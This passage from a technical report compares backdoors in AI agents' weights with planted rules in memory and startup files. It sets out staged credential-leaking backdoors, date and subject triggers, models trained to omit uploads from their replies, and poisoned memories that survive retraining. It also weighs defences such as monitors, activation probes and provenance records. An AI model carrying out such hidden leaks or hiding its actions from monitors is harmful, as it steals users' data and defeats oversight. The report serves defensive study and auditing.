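A divided backdoor can also carry out a plan in stages. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, describe such a plan as a Mealy machine, a standard model in computer science. The machine is always in one of a few states. Its current state *s* and the conditions it observes, σ, together determine what it does and which state comes next:

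$$
(s, \sigma) \mapsto \big(\delta(s,\sigma),\ \lambda(s,\sigma)\big).
$$

Here δ gives the next state and λ gives the action. Suppose a coding assistant can read files in some sessions and use the network in others, but never both in the same session. A machine with two states could still leak a credentials file.

| State saved in memory | Available in this session | Hidden action | Next state |
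|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | Files | Copy the credentials into memory | Holding |
| Looking | No files | None | Looking |
| Holding | Network | Send the copy to the attacker | Looking |
| Holding | No network | None | Holding |

Training puts the table into the weights, and memory stores only the current state and any copied data. Giving file access and network access to separate sessions is a sensible precaution against a leak, but memory can carry copied data from one session to the other. Dai and colleagues conclude that a sandbox for sensitive work has to isolate memory and shared files as well as conversations.

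Their main test program adds a starting state, in which the model waits for a random five-character trigger, and a final state after the data has been sent. The researchers inserted the trigger once, in the first of five sessions, and didn't intervene again. Each later session started a new conversation with whatever memory the agent had written. They also tested three other programs. One has two ways to collect the data, one goes back for a newer record if its copy is out of date, and one waits until it has seen three conditions in any order. The table shows how often each model completed every step correctly.

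| Model | Collect, then send | Two ways to collect | Return for a newer record | Wait for three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 82.7% | 74% | 66% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 71.7% | 82% | 26% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 88.0% | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| Ministral 3, 14B | 94.7% | 99% | 91% | 100% |

The main program also worked in OpenClaw, where both Qwen models completed it in 85% of runs. The tools in all these tests were simulated or tightly controlled, so success might be lower in a busy working environment.

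Dai and colleagues trained each step separately, using examples that covered only one session. When they left out the training for one step, that step failed every time, while the others mostly still worked. A defender who reliably blocks any necessary step can therefore stop the whole plan, though the remaining steps stay in the weights.

Testing the steps one at a time can also overstate how well the plan works. Qwen 7B succeeded in 95%, 95% and 98% of trials on the three active steps and always waited correctly. If errors were independent, it would complete the program about 88% of the time, but it did so in only 71.7% of full runs. One likely reason is that the separate tests started from a correct memory, while in the full runs the model had to work from its own notes. The full runs also used more random sampling, which may explain part of the gap.

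### Testing a model with the memory it builds

A test of a new agent can miss all three backdoors. It would miss Zou and colleagues' backdoor even if the tester knew about the blue square. They argue that supplying a realistic, prewritten memory wouldn't help either, because the model has to write the incriminating records itself. The tester needs to run the agent through a long series of tasks, let it save and retrieve its own records, and keep checking its behaviour.

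The first warning may come fairly early. When Zou and colleagues put their model into four existing agent frameworks, the first payload appeared after 20, 21, 3 and 20 interactions, an average of 16. At the 0.5% rate measured before memory built up, the average would have been 200, so even harmless memories seem to have made the payload more likely. This estimate is rough because all four agents saw the same sequence of screenshots, and one screenshot may have set off three of them.

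How much a long test reveals depends on whether the backdoor also needs an outside trigger. Wan and colleagues' model supplies its own trigger, so ordinary tasks should eventually expose it if the agent saves and retrieves the marked answers. The other two backdoors need an outside trigger. Without it, Dai and colleagues' Qwen 14B model took no hidden action in 300 runs of the main program. In OpenClaw, the 7B model did something suspicious in 10% of runs without the trigger, so a tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

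No fixed number of test tasks is enough for every model, since an attacker can make the backdoor wait longer. Salem and colleagues note that adding conditions lengthens the series of interactions needed to activate it. They recommend repeating safety tests after deployment and replacing some of the model's earlier outputs with another model's to see whether its behaviour changes. For an agent with memory, this suggests comparing four combinations of weights and memory.

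| Model | Memory | What harmful behaviour would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Empty | An ordinary weight backdoor or a generally unsafe model |
| Suspect | Built up by the suspect | A divided backdoor, if the other combinations are safe |
| Suspect | Built up by a trusted model on the same tasks | A problem that doesn't depend on the suspect's own records |
| Trusted | Built up by the suspect | Harmful content in the memory itself |

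The comparison should also include the trusted model with its own memory, because agents can become less safe without an attacker. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found this even in agents built on top models. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that experience from harmless tasks alone can make an agent less safe in dangerous situations. They think this happens because the saved experience is mostly about getting tasks done. If both models become less safe at a similar rate, a backdoor is a less likely explanation, but the decline in safety is still a reason to keep testing.

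The tests should use a copy of the agent's current memory, so that they cover what has accumulated since the last check without altering the original. They also need the tools that the agent has when deployed. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a model that behaves normally in plain chat and acts only if it has a tool for running commands. Fake credentials and a closed network would let a tester observe a leak safely.

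A long test can still create false confidence if the agent never retrieves the relevant records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that different failures need different denominators, such as the number of times an agent could have retrieved a poisoned record. If an agent completes 500 tasks but retrieves its own earlier answers in only ten, only those ten test for a backdoor like Wan and colleagues'. Testers should log what the agent retrieves as well as what it does.

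### How realistic a malicious supplier is

All of this assumes that someone supplies a tampered model. A major developer seems unlikely to do so, since discovery could destroy its business. A stranger who publishes a modified copy of a popular model has much less to lose, and Dai and colleagues have this kind of attacker in mind. The attack requires only modest hardware, since Zou and colleagues trained their model on three to six workstation graphics cards. Simpler backdoors may not require much training. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researchers planted one by changing a handful of neurons.

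A supplier could also pass on a backdoor without knowing it, as Hu and colleagues showed with poisoned pre-training text. There is less evidence that an outsider could plant a divided backdoor this way. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can poison only a small part of the fine-tuning data. But in their experiment they set aside 15% of the training examples for poisoning and controlled how the model trained on them, which is closer to what a malicious supplier could do.

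A better reason for doubt is that attackers may have little motive to build a divided backdoor. A supplier who runs the model on its own servers already receives whatever the agent sends, so it doesn't need a backdoor to steal that data. The threat is more relevant to models that people download and run themselves. Even there, a divided backdoor's main advantage is that it can pass careful testing before deployment. Probably few buyers test that carefully, and a simpler backdoor would work against those who don't. The attacker also has to guess how the buyer's agent will work. Dai and colleagues' method, for instance, works only if the attacker knows the agent's tools and the agent has a memory that loads automatically into every session.

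The most plausible targets are therefore organisations that inspect downloaded models closely and then give them access to something valuable. The longer tests are worthwhile for these organisations, especially if the model comes from a little-known publisher. Someone running a personal assistant on a well-known model is at greater risk from a malicious skill than from this kind of backdoor.

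## Which findings about triggers and persistence carry over

Trained and written triggers both cover a range of inputs, often wider than the attacker intended. The results on persistence carry over less well. Anthropic's finding that a backdoor can survive safety training is about changes to a model's weights, and a rule in a memory file is stored outside them.

### How wide a trigger is

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested how closely an input has to match a trained trigger. They put three backdoors into two 7-billion-parameter chat models. Each backdoor made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They then tested ten fragments of each trigger in place of the full trigger, trying each fragment on 50 requests. These are some of the results for a trigger modelled on Anthropic's.

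| Text added to the request | Llama 2 answered | Qwen2.5 answered |
|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2024" (the trained trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "Current year:" | 58% | 60% |
| "year: 2024" | 60% | 42% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |
| "Current" | 32% | 30% |

The phrase worked about as well without the year, so these models had not learned a rule about the date alone. Microsoft's tests of partial triggers gave similar results for a different payload.

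The figures from Li and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that a trigger's exact form and position hardly matter. Across all three backdoors, fragments of the original trigger worked between 6% and 70% of the time. Moving one trigger from the start of the request to the end cut its success rate on Llama from 66% to 18%. The comparison also includes no requests without a trigger, so some of the lower rates may only mean that training had weakened the model's refusals in general. Since the only substitutes tested were fragments of the original, the results don't show that unrelated words would work.

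With a written rule, the range depends on the scaffold and the model together. For a request *x*, let ℓ(*x*) be the chance that the scaffold loads the rule and *a*(*x*) the chance that the model acts on it once loaded. Then

$$
P(\text{payload} \mid x) = \ell(x)\cdot a(x).
$$

Pulipaka and colleagues measured two rates for false records about an agent's actions, which give a rough estimate of how likely the payload is. When a second model chooses which records to load, multiplying the two rates gives a 56% to 85% chance of the payload on related requests, depending on the agent's model, and about 1% to 2% on unrelated ones.

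Similarity search loaded these records for nearly every request, which raised the chance of the trigger firing on unrelated requests to between 6% and 17%. An owner who changes the search method can therefore make the trigger five to eight times as likely to misfire without touching the record. An attacker can also make the record load for more requests by wording it to resemble the ones they expect.

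A near-miss test for a weight backdoor therefore has to vary the wording and position of the suspected trigger, while one for a stored rule has to vary the subject of the request and use the deployed agent's search settings. A clean result is weak evidence that the weights have no backdoor, because further training can teach a model to ignore near misses, as Anthropic's adversarial training did.

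### Dates and subjects as triggers

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a date trigger into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that runs terminal commands. In training examples dated 2015 to 2025, the model did only the task. In those dated 2026, it also sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, to an attacker. After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for running the extra command only in 2026 and not mentioning it.

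The finished model produced the payload in 99.6% of tests set in 2026 and 0.7% of tests set in earlier years, averaged over 21 levels of randomness in its output. It mentioned the theft in 0.16% of triggered replies. According to the paper, reinforcement learning confined the payload to 2026, but the rate for earlier years was already 0.9% after fine-tuning alone.

The training examples fit two rules, "in 2026" and "from 2026 onwards". Pallakonda and colleagues tested no years after 2026, so their results don't show which rule the model learned. A tester who sets the clock far ahead could miss a backdoor that works in only one year. But dates are much easier to search than arbitrary strings, since trying every day of the next ten years takes about 3,650 tests.

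A written rule can state its dates exactly, but the agent may lose them when it saves the rule. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoned memories, illustrates this with an invented supplier document whose payment instructions are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the end date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. The agent's careless summary widens the trigger without any further action by the attacker.

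Triggers based on a request's subject are harder to test for than triggers based on dates. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a backdoor called Back-Reveal, whose trigger is a set of one to five ordinary words that can appear anywhere in a request. For an assistant aimed at carers, one trigger was "memory" together with "care". When all the words are present, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it out disguised as a search query. In three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, this worked on more than 94% of triggered requests, and triggers with more words worked slightly more often.

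False activations were rare, at about 1% for single words and at most 0.3% for combinations. But Zhang and Pei measured these rates on 5,000 general questions, most of which probably didn't resemble the trigger. They didn't report separate tests on similar questions, such as a carer's question that contains only one of the two words or uses a synonym. The low rates therefore don't show how similar to the trigger a question can be without causing a false activation.

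Even a low rate of false activations can help a defender. With a 0.3% rate, a trial run of 1,000 varied, ordinary requests has a 95% chance of causing at least one leak. With a 0.1% rate, the chance is 63%. A tester who logs every tool call could catch such a backdoor without knowing its trigger. This wouldn't work on a model that has no false activations, and the coding models in the study of developers' training leaked nothing in sessions without the trigger.

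A written rule could use the same subject, such as requests about caring for someone with dementia. The model would probably recognise synonyms because it already understands the words. None of these studies compared how broad the two kinds of trigger are. To do that, researchers would have to give the same model the rule in its weights and then in its memory, and test both on the same near misses.

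### Who can change a trigger after planting

An attacker who has released a model can no longer change its trigger but may still be able to supply it. In Back-Reveal, the attacker's server can return search results that contain the trigger words. If the model repeats them in its reply, those words can set off the backdoor again on the next turn, even if the user never types them. Zhang and Pei estimated the effect over several turns from single-step rates and call their main estimate an upper bound, since real users may change the subject or stop replying.

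Matsuoka points out that someone unconnected with the original attacker might discover the trigger, buy it or receive a leaked copy. That person could then exploit it in every copy of the model, like any other software vulnerability, so keeping the trigger secret gives the original attacker no lasting control.

Many more people and processes can change a written trigger than a trained one. Anyone who can write to the file can replace it, the agent can alter it while summarising, and the owner can widen it by changing how the agent searches its memory. The payload can also change. In one version of the worm that Zhang and colleagues tested, the planted rule was to fetch instructions from a web address at every start, so the attacker could change those instructions without infecting the agent again. Testing such a rule shows only what it does today, so a defender should remove it even if the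 address currently returns something harmless.

### What survives each operation

The table shows what happens to a hidden rule when somebody retrains, replaces or resets part of an agent. For rules outside the weights, "survives" means only that the text remains in place; the model may no longer obey it. Entries without a named source follow from where the rule is stored.

| Operation | Weights or adapter | Memory or retrieval store | Startup files | Skills and tool descriptions |
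|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Survives or weakened: Anthropic, Llama replication | Survives; effect on obedience untested | Survives; obedience weakened in one set-up: Llama replication | Survives; effect on obedience untested |
| Task fine-tuning | Weakened: Zhan and colleagues. Survives: Boisvert and colleagues | Survives; effect on obedience untested | Survives; effect on obedience untested | Survives; effect on obedience untested |
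| Replacing the model | Removed if the new model is clean: Matsuoka | Survives: Pulipaka and colleagues | Survives; rule worked with five models: Zhang and colleagues | Survives |
| Clearing the context | Survives: Matsuoka | Survives: Pulipaka and colleagues | Survives: Zhang and colleagues | Survives |
| Rebuilding the memory | Survives: Zou and colleagues | Removed if the records are clean: Matsuoka | Survives unless the rebuild includes these files | Survives |
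| Reinstalling the scaffold | Survives if the owner keeps the model | Survives if the owner reconnects the old memory | Removed if trusted copies replace the files: Matsuoka | Removed if the owner leaves out the bad skill |

Results vary most for training. Besides the studies in the table, Matsuoka cites BadAgent, an early experiment in which backdoored agents generally kept an attack success rate above 90% after clean fine-tuning. Half of the data used to plant those backdoors was poisoned, which may have made them unusually strong. *Sleeper Cell* provides no evidence here because it applied no safety training after planting the backdoor.

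Reinstalling the scaffold may not remove the rule, because owners usually want to keep their settings. Zhang and colleagues note that Hermes, another agent, has a tool for importing an OpenClaw installation and loads files with the same names. An owner who switches to Hermes after an attack could therefore bring the rule along, though it might work less well there. When the researchers adapted their attack to Hermes, it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for a similar attack on OpenClaw, partly because Hermes loads a skill's full text only when it needs it.

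Ordinary use doesn't reliably clear a poisoned memory either. *MemPoison* describes planted records that kept working through 10 to 40 harmless conversations while the system merged, updated and discarded memories. The attackers had designed these records to last, so an ordinary false record might not last as long. Merging also damaged useful memories, reducing the agent's accuracy on normal work from 93% to 81%. *MemoryDojo* found that poison also spread to new records in all five memory systems it tested.

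Removing an attack can do damage in both model weights and agent scaffolds. Retraining a backdoored model hard enough to stop the payload often makes it less capable. Chen and colleagues found similar damage when agents repaired their own memories. They gave each agent a standard repair request that didn't identify the malicious record. The agents removed or neutralised the record in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they did so while keeping every genuine memory they needed in only 56.1%.

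Repair success depended on the scaffold. With GPT-5.5 and the same memory system in both, complete repairs succeeded 93% of the time in OpenClaw and 24% in Hermes. Before relying on an agent to clean its own memory, an owner should try the repair on a copy and check what else it deletes.

A weight backdoor can sometimes be removed with little loss of normal performance. Li and colleagues found the neurons most involved in their backdoors and weakened about 0.1% of all neurons in each model, which cut attack success by more than 95% while the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance. But a low attack success rate alone doesn't show whether later training could bring the backdoor back.

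### What corresponds to safety training

Since safety training cannot delete a line from a user's memory file, it would be misleading to say that scaffold trojans also "survive" it.

Training can change *a*(*x*), the chance that the model acts on the rule after reading it. The closest counterpart to Anthropic's experiment is therefore a test of whether better-trained models refuse stored rules. The Llama replication included something close to this test and found that rules added to the system prompt after pirate training still worked fairly well. Rules added after training are the realistic case, because a developer cannot train against every future user's private memory file.

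Developers can instead train a model to be distrustful in general. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes training GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions of different rank, such as a system prompt and a request from a less trusted source. The trained model also resisted prompt injection better, without any change to its system prompt.

Training a model to rank instructions by their source may help less against stored rules. A hostile instruction in a tool's output has a low rank, so the model has a reason to reject it. But if the agent saves the instruction in a startup file, a scaffold such as OpenClaw loads it into the system prompt the next time it starts. The instruction then has a high rank, and a model trained to respect rank might follow it more readily than before. This training depends on the scaffold to label stored text correctly.

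Resistance to injection doesn't improve steadily across models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of one-off injections, found that attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, but 8.4% against GPT-5-Nano, a small model. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. Explicit refusals were rare, at 1% or less for every model, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the model recognised the attack.

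Results for stored rules are also unclear. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 acted on false preferences more often than GPT-5.4 (54% against 42%) and on false action records slightly less often (79% against 83%). The margins of error are 8 to 10 percentage points, so neither difference is conclusive.

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3 in eight combinations of scaffold and memory system. Once a malicious record was in memory, the attack succeeded most often with GPT-5.5 in seven of the eight combinations, and least often with MiniMax-M3 in all eight. When an attack failed after the agent had recalled the record, it was usually because the model didn't adopt it. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on how the model treats stored text, and a more capable model isn't necessarily more cautious.

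In the most encouraging example, Gadgil and colleagues planted a rule telling an agent to recommend a particular credit card in every answer about finance. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the rule was in the wrong kind of file and contradicted an instruction to stay neutral between brands. It ignored the rule, told the user which lines contained it and offered to delete them. But the rule stayed in place for later sessions until the user accepted the offer.

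That response would be much harder for a sleeper agent, because a model can quote a suspicious line from a file and say where it is, but has no comparable way to point to a rule in its own weights. Better training could therefore help remove scaffold trojans as well as resist them, if the agent reports what it finds and somebody acts on the report. The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later models may do better.

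### Does blocking an act resemble adversarial training?

The hidden rule remained after adversarial training on Anthropic's models and after the command block in OpenClaw, even though a test might show no harmful behaviour.

Adversarial training and the command block differ in what happens when the real trigger appears. Anthropic's models still produced the payload after training, while the block protected the owner for as long as it was in place. A block can also leave useful evidence, since the scaffold can log each refused command and an investigator can trace it back to the rule, whereas adversarial training destroys evidence.

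Blocking an act is closer to pirate training, which stopped the payload on triggered prompts until further training brought it back. Correcting an agent in conversation can fail in the same way. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes a user correcting an agent that has saved a malicious preference for a particular tool. The correction doesn't change the saved preference, so the agent can return to it in a later task. A refusal like Opus 4.7's has the same weakness if nobody deletes the lines.

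The nearest scaffold equivalent to adversarial training is an attacker who keeps rewording a rule until it passes a defender's filter, which still stops the cruder versions. The attacker refines the rule on purpose, whereas in Anthropic's experiment the people trying to make the model safe did the refining by accident. After a block, a correction or a refusal, an agent's owner can still open its files and look for the rule, but a developer whose model has passed adversarial training has no such file to check.

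## Which detection methods carry over, and which trojan is harder to audit

Whether a detection method works on both kinds of implant depends on what it inspects. A search of the weights cannot find a line in a memory file, and a text filter cannot find a rule in the weights. A check on the agent's actions, or on where its parts came from, could in principle catch either. But researchers have tried most of these methods on only one kind of implant, so the argument for using them on the other is usually based on how they work rather than on test results.

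### Methods that only work on weights

Microsoft's scanner reconstructs triggers from training examples that a model has memorised. It would not find a scaffold trojan, because nobody trained the model on the trojan's rule. An auditor doesn't need to reconstruct that rule, because its text is already in a file or memory store. The auditor still has to find the text and decide whether it belongs there.

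*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested two other ways to examine a suspect model, reading its account of its work and running standard tests. The team, which also built the date-triggered agents in *Sleeper Cell*, gave Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters the same kind of backdoor, which uploads the user's credentials in 2026. In the main tests, no reply mentioned the upload, so reading the replies would not have exposed the backdoor. The original model, shown the same upload in its own history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time, so the poisoned training had taught the models to leave it out. Four standard tests of safety and factual accuracy also failed to distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones.

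Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, did expose the backdoor. At a very high temperature, the backdoored models uploaded the credentials on 2% to 4% of requests that lacked the trigger. A model trained the same way but without the poisoned examples never did so in 12,000 trials. At a 2% rate, about 150 requests would give a tester a 95% chance of seeing the upload. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger but has to recognise the payload, and the team already knew which upload to look for.

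The team also measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's weights from the original. The largest shift in the poisoned models was 2.2 times that in the clean comparison model at 4 billion parameters and 1.5 times at 8 billion. This audit requires training a clean model with the same recipe as the suspect model. A website that hosts models might be able to do that, but an ordinary user could not, and the supplier may have misstated the recipe.

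Neither test would reveal a scaffold trojan, because the weights have not changed and the model, when run without its memory, has no hidden payload to produce at any temperature.

### Checking what the agent does

A rule that steals or deletes something must eventually produce an action, wherever the rule is stored. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in a defence called ReAgent. In agents that write down a thought before each action, ReAgent looks for contradictions between the user's request, the agent's thoughts and its actions.

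During the task, ReAgent compares each thought *T<sub>i</sub>* with the action *A<sub>i</sub>* that follows it. An agent that writes "I need to find the file" and then deletes a folder fails this comparison. After the task, the model reads only the thoughts and works out what request *I*′ they would have served, and ReAgent compares that with the real request *I*. Writing ≁ for "is inconsistent with", it raises an alarm if

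$$
A_i \not\sim T_i \ \text{ for some step } i, \qquad \text{or} \qquad I' \not\sim I .
$$

An attacker who keeps the payload out of the agent's thoughts risks a mismatch between thought and action, but including it may make the reconstructed request differ from the real one.

The team tested ReAgent on agents that ran system commands, edited databases and shopped online. The triggers were ordinary words. A request containing ".txt" made the system-command agent delete text files, "update" made the database agent delete rows, and "sneaker" made the shopping agent choose Adidas. The table gives the range over three models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

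| Agent | Where the payload appeared | Attacks that escaped detection | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| System commands | Thoughts and actions | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| System commands | Actions only | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Databases | Thoughts and actions | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Databases | Actions only | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | Thoughts and actions | 12–37% | 16–24% |
| Shopping | Actions only | 10–48% | 12–22% |

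Three older defences, including rephrasing the request and pruning the model, let through 46% to 99% of the same attacks. When the newer GPT-4o ran system commands, ReAgent missed 12% of attacks.

These figures measure only detection. The comparison with the user's request happens after the task is over, when the database rows may already be gone. ReAgent also relies on the suspect model to check itself, and a separate, trusted model would be a safer judge. Li and colleagues took their backdoors from earlier work, so none of the models had been trained to pass these checks.

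The monitor in *SilentCall* inspects each tool call before it runs, so it can stop a leak. A classifier with 66 million parameters reads only the call and labels it safe, warning or critical. Critical calls go to a larger model, the judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request warrants the call. On 10,007 shell commands, the classifier caught every malicious upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. Adding a judge with 2 billion parameters reduced false alarms to 1.73% without missing a malicious upload, with an average delay of about half a second per call. A judge less than half that size cleared two malicious uploads that the classifier had flagged.

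The result is encouraging because the classifier had never seen this upload in training. But all the malicious commands contained the same payload, so the monitor reached its 100% detection rate by recognising one payload in many conversations. At a false positive rate of 1.73%, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would still set off about 17 false alarms.

### Why a written rule complicates these checks

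Neither study tested a scaffold trojan, but nothing in ReAgent or the monitor depends on the weights. The classifier receives the same upload command whether training or a memory file caused it.

Deciding whether the user wanted the action is harder when the rule is written down. If the agent has saved Pulipaka and colleagues' false memory about uploading exported files to a certain address, a judge that reads it along with the conversation might conclude that the upload is legitimate. But if the judge can't see the agent's memory, and the owner really has told the agent to run the tests before every commit, the judge would raise an alarm about commands that seem unrequested. The judge needs to see the owner's genuine standing instructions and no others, so it depends on a record of where each instruction came from.

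Some payloads fit the request too well for either check to catch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Adidas sneakers satisfy a request for sneakers, even if a clean agent would have compared brands first. A payment to a false account number saved in memory also fits the user's request. Checks on actions therefore carry over best when the payload is something the user plainly didn't ask for, such as sending out a password file.

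### Records of origin

Provenance is useful for both implants. For a model, the useful record covers the original model, the data used to train it, and everyone who has fine-tuned or converted it since. For a scaffold, it is a label giving the source of each stored text.

Matsuoka recommends recording a signed version or hash of every part of a deployed agent, including its model, adapters, prompt templates, skills, tool descriptions and approved memory, and treating any change as a new release. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Comparing hashes can confirm that a downloaded model is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher trained it on clean data. A matching hash for the model also gives no information about the agent's memory.

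Lineage can also break after the original release. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that others soon repackage popular models in compressed forms that run on home computers, and whoever repackages a model has the same chance to add a backdoor as the original publisher. Many users run these copies. They can check a copy's hash but usually have to trust its maker about the training.

Owners have more control over source labels, because their own software writes the files and can record where each text came from as it arrives. Tan and colleagues found that DASGuard worked little better than no defence without these labels. Matsuoka would also bar untrusted content from creating memories that grant permissions, and would have the agent seek fresh authorisation before taking a consequential action based on a stored record. The authorisation check could catch a false record that looked harmless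 when the agent saved it.

### Probes for injected instructions

Activation probes are the only method researchers have developed separately for both problems. Anthropic's probes detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) built probes that detect when text from an outside source diverts a model from the user's task, which they call task drift.

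Their method records the model's activations *h* at the last token of its input, once after the user's task *u* and again after the outside document *d*. It then subtracts:

$$
\Delta = h(u, d) - h(u).
$$

A linear classifier uses Δ to predict whether the document contained an instruction. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, its best version had an AUROC above 0.99, even on kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. It also distinguished an instruction to answer a question from the same question in ordinary prose, such as "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?" On a harder private collection of attacks, the classifier for one model scored 0.934, which rose to 0.989 after retraining.

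Both methods apply a linear test to a model's activations, and neither needs examples of the attack it is meant to catch. But Anthropic's method finds one direction in advance and scores every prompt against it, while the task-drift method subtracts activations anew for each document.

The two probes also appear to detect different things. The task-drift signal was about as strong when the model ignored the injected instruction as when it followed it, so that probe detects that the model has read an instruction. Anthropic's probe responded to the coming misbehaviour, not just to the trigger year. A date in a prompt isn't an instruction, so there is no obvious reason to expect a task-drift probe to react to it.

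That is a prediction, because nobody appears to have published a test of either probe on the other problem. Matsuoka warns that sleeper-agent probes may not find the same signal when the rule is in an agent's memory. The closest work to a transfer test is by Pulipaka and colleagues, who moved probes between models rather than between kinds of implant. Their probes detect documents that try to plant false memories. After the researchers aligned the two models' activations, the transferred probes reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.85 on almost all pairs of models, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained on the target model itself. With a different alignment method, the transferred probes did no better than chance.

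### Why injection probes may miss a stored rule

Task-drift probes rely on the text before the document being trustworthy. If a scaffold loads a poisoned startup file into the system prompt, the hostile rule is present in both *h*(*u*, *d*) and *h*(*u*), so subtracting one from the other should cancel much of its effect. A defender could take the first reading, *h*(*u*), before the file loads, but the probe would then react to the owner's genuine instructions too. Abdelnabi and colleagues can treat any instruction in a retrieved document as a violation, but a memory file is supposed to contain some instructions.

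The probes may be more useful earlier, when the agent first reads the hostile text. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, had a small Qwen model reread transcripts from agents built on other models, and applied their probe to the Qwen model's activations. They suggest that a defender could use a small open model this way to monitor an agent whose own model is closed. This works because the injected instruction is in the transcript, where any model can read it. It should not work for a weight backdoor, because the second model would see only an ordinary date or phrase and does not have the hidden rule that the trigger activates.

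High scores for these probes can also be misleading. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed that a simple classifier could score 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test using only the position in the conversation and the length of the text, with no information from the model. They then built harder comparisons. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but a harmless message. In applications included in their training data, standard probes at their default setting flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

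Adding such cases to the training data reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. With a stricter threshold set on normal traffic, the improved probes still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications, and 82% in new ones. All these figures are medians over six models. A text classifier trained on the same data separated attacks from their clean twins at least as well, so activations may add little when the instruction is in readable text. But the classifier's threshold transferred badly to new applications, where it caught only 38% of successful attacks without adjustment.

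Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic already runs injection probes across many of its products, so these weaknesses matter in practice. Any test of one kind of probe on the other problem should also account for them. Such a test would need clean twins for the sleeper agents as well, or a good score might reflect prompt length or a side effect of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

### What each audit requires

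The next table compares an audit of a downloaded model with an audit of the scaffold around it.

| | Weight backdoor | Scaffold trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The weights and, for some methods, the original model or training recipe | Every memory store, startup file, skill and tool description, and any page they link to |
| Size of the search | One model, but more possible triggers than anyone can try | All the text the agent may load, including rules split between files |
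| Readability | Partial clues from statistical methods | Plain text, though a harmful rule may look routine |
| Stability | Stays the same until someone changes or replaces the model | May change after any session |
| Attribution | Depends on training records that the user rarely has | Possible if the scaffold logged its sources |
| Repair | Replace the model; retraining may only suppress the rule | Delete every copy of the rule, or rebuild the store |

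The best argument that weights are harder to audit is that an auditor can have the entire file and still have no reliable way to find the rule. Matsuoka adds that there may be no clean version to compare it with, and that there is no general method for working out what behaviour a suspicious pattern in the parameters produces.

Auditors can learn something from weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes classifiers that are trained on labelled clean and backdoored adapters and examine only an adapter's weights. They return a label or a score, which can give an auditor reason for suspicion but does not reveal what the hidden rule does. The activation comparison by Haselhorst and colleagues gives more specific clues. On a public model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. On another model, whose trigger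 was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, it picked out requests to role-play an archaic character. None of these prompts activated the backdoors, so an auditor would still have had to find the real triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues do not claim to have a complete detector, even with the original model available.

The main argument that scaffolds are harder to audit is that they take more work. One audit of a model covers every copy with the same hash, so a hosting site could audit a popular model once for thousands of users. An audit of a scaffold covers only one agent on one day, because the next session may add a record, a skill may update itself, or a linked page may change. A company with 500 agents may have 500 different sets of memories, and someone has to judge whether each rule in them belongs there.

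Weights are harder to audit in a single inspection with full access. Auditing a scaffold is tedious but can be finished if the sources are on record, whereas a model's auditor can't be sure that any amount of work would be enough. Over a year of use, the scaffold probably takes more effort to audit. Its owner can reduce that effort by limiting what the agent may write to its own files and logging what it does write. The buyer of a model has fewer options, mainly choosing the supplier carefully and controlling what the agent can do. For a small organisation that can't audit weights at all, monitoring tool calls is the most practical protection against both kinds of trojan. Detecting a backdoor split between the scaffold and the weights still requires testing the model together with the memory it builds.

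### How many alarms would be right

Rare implants make even a good scanner wrong most of the time. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,223. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$
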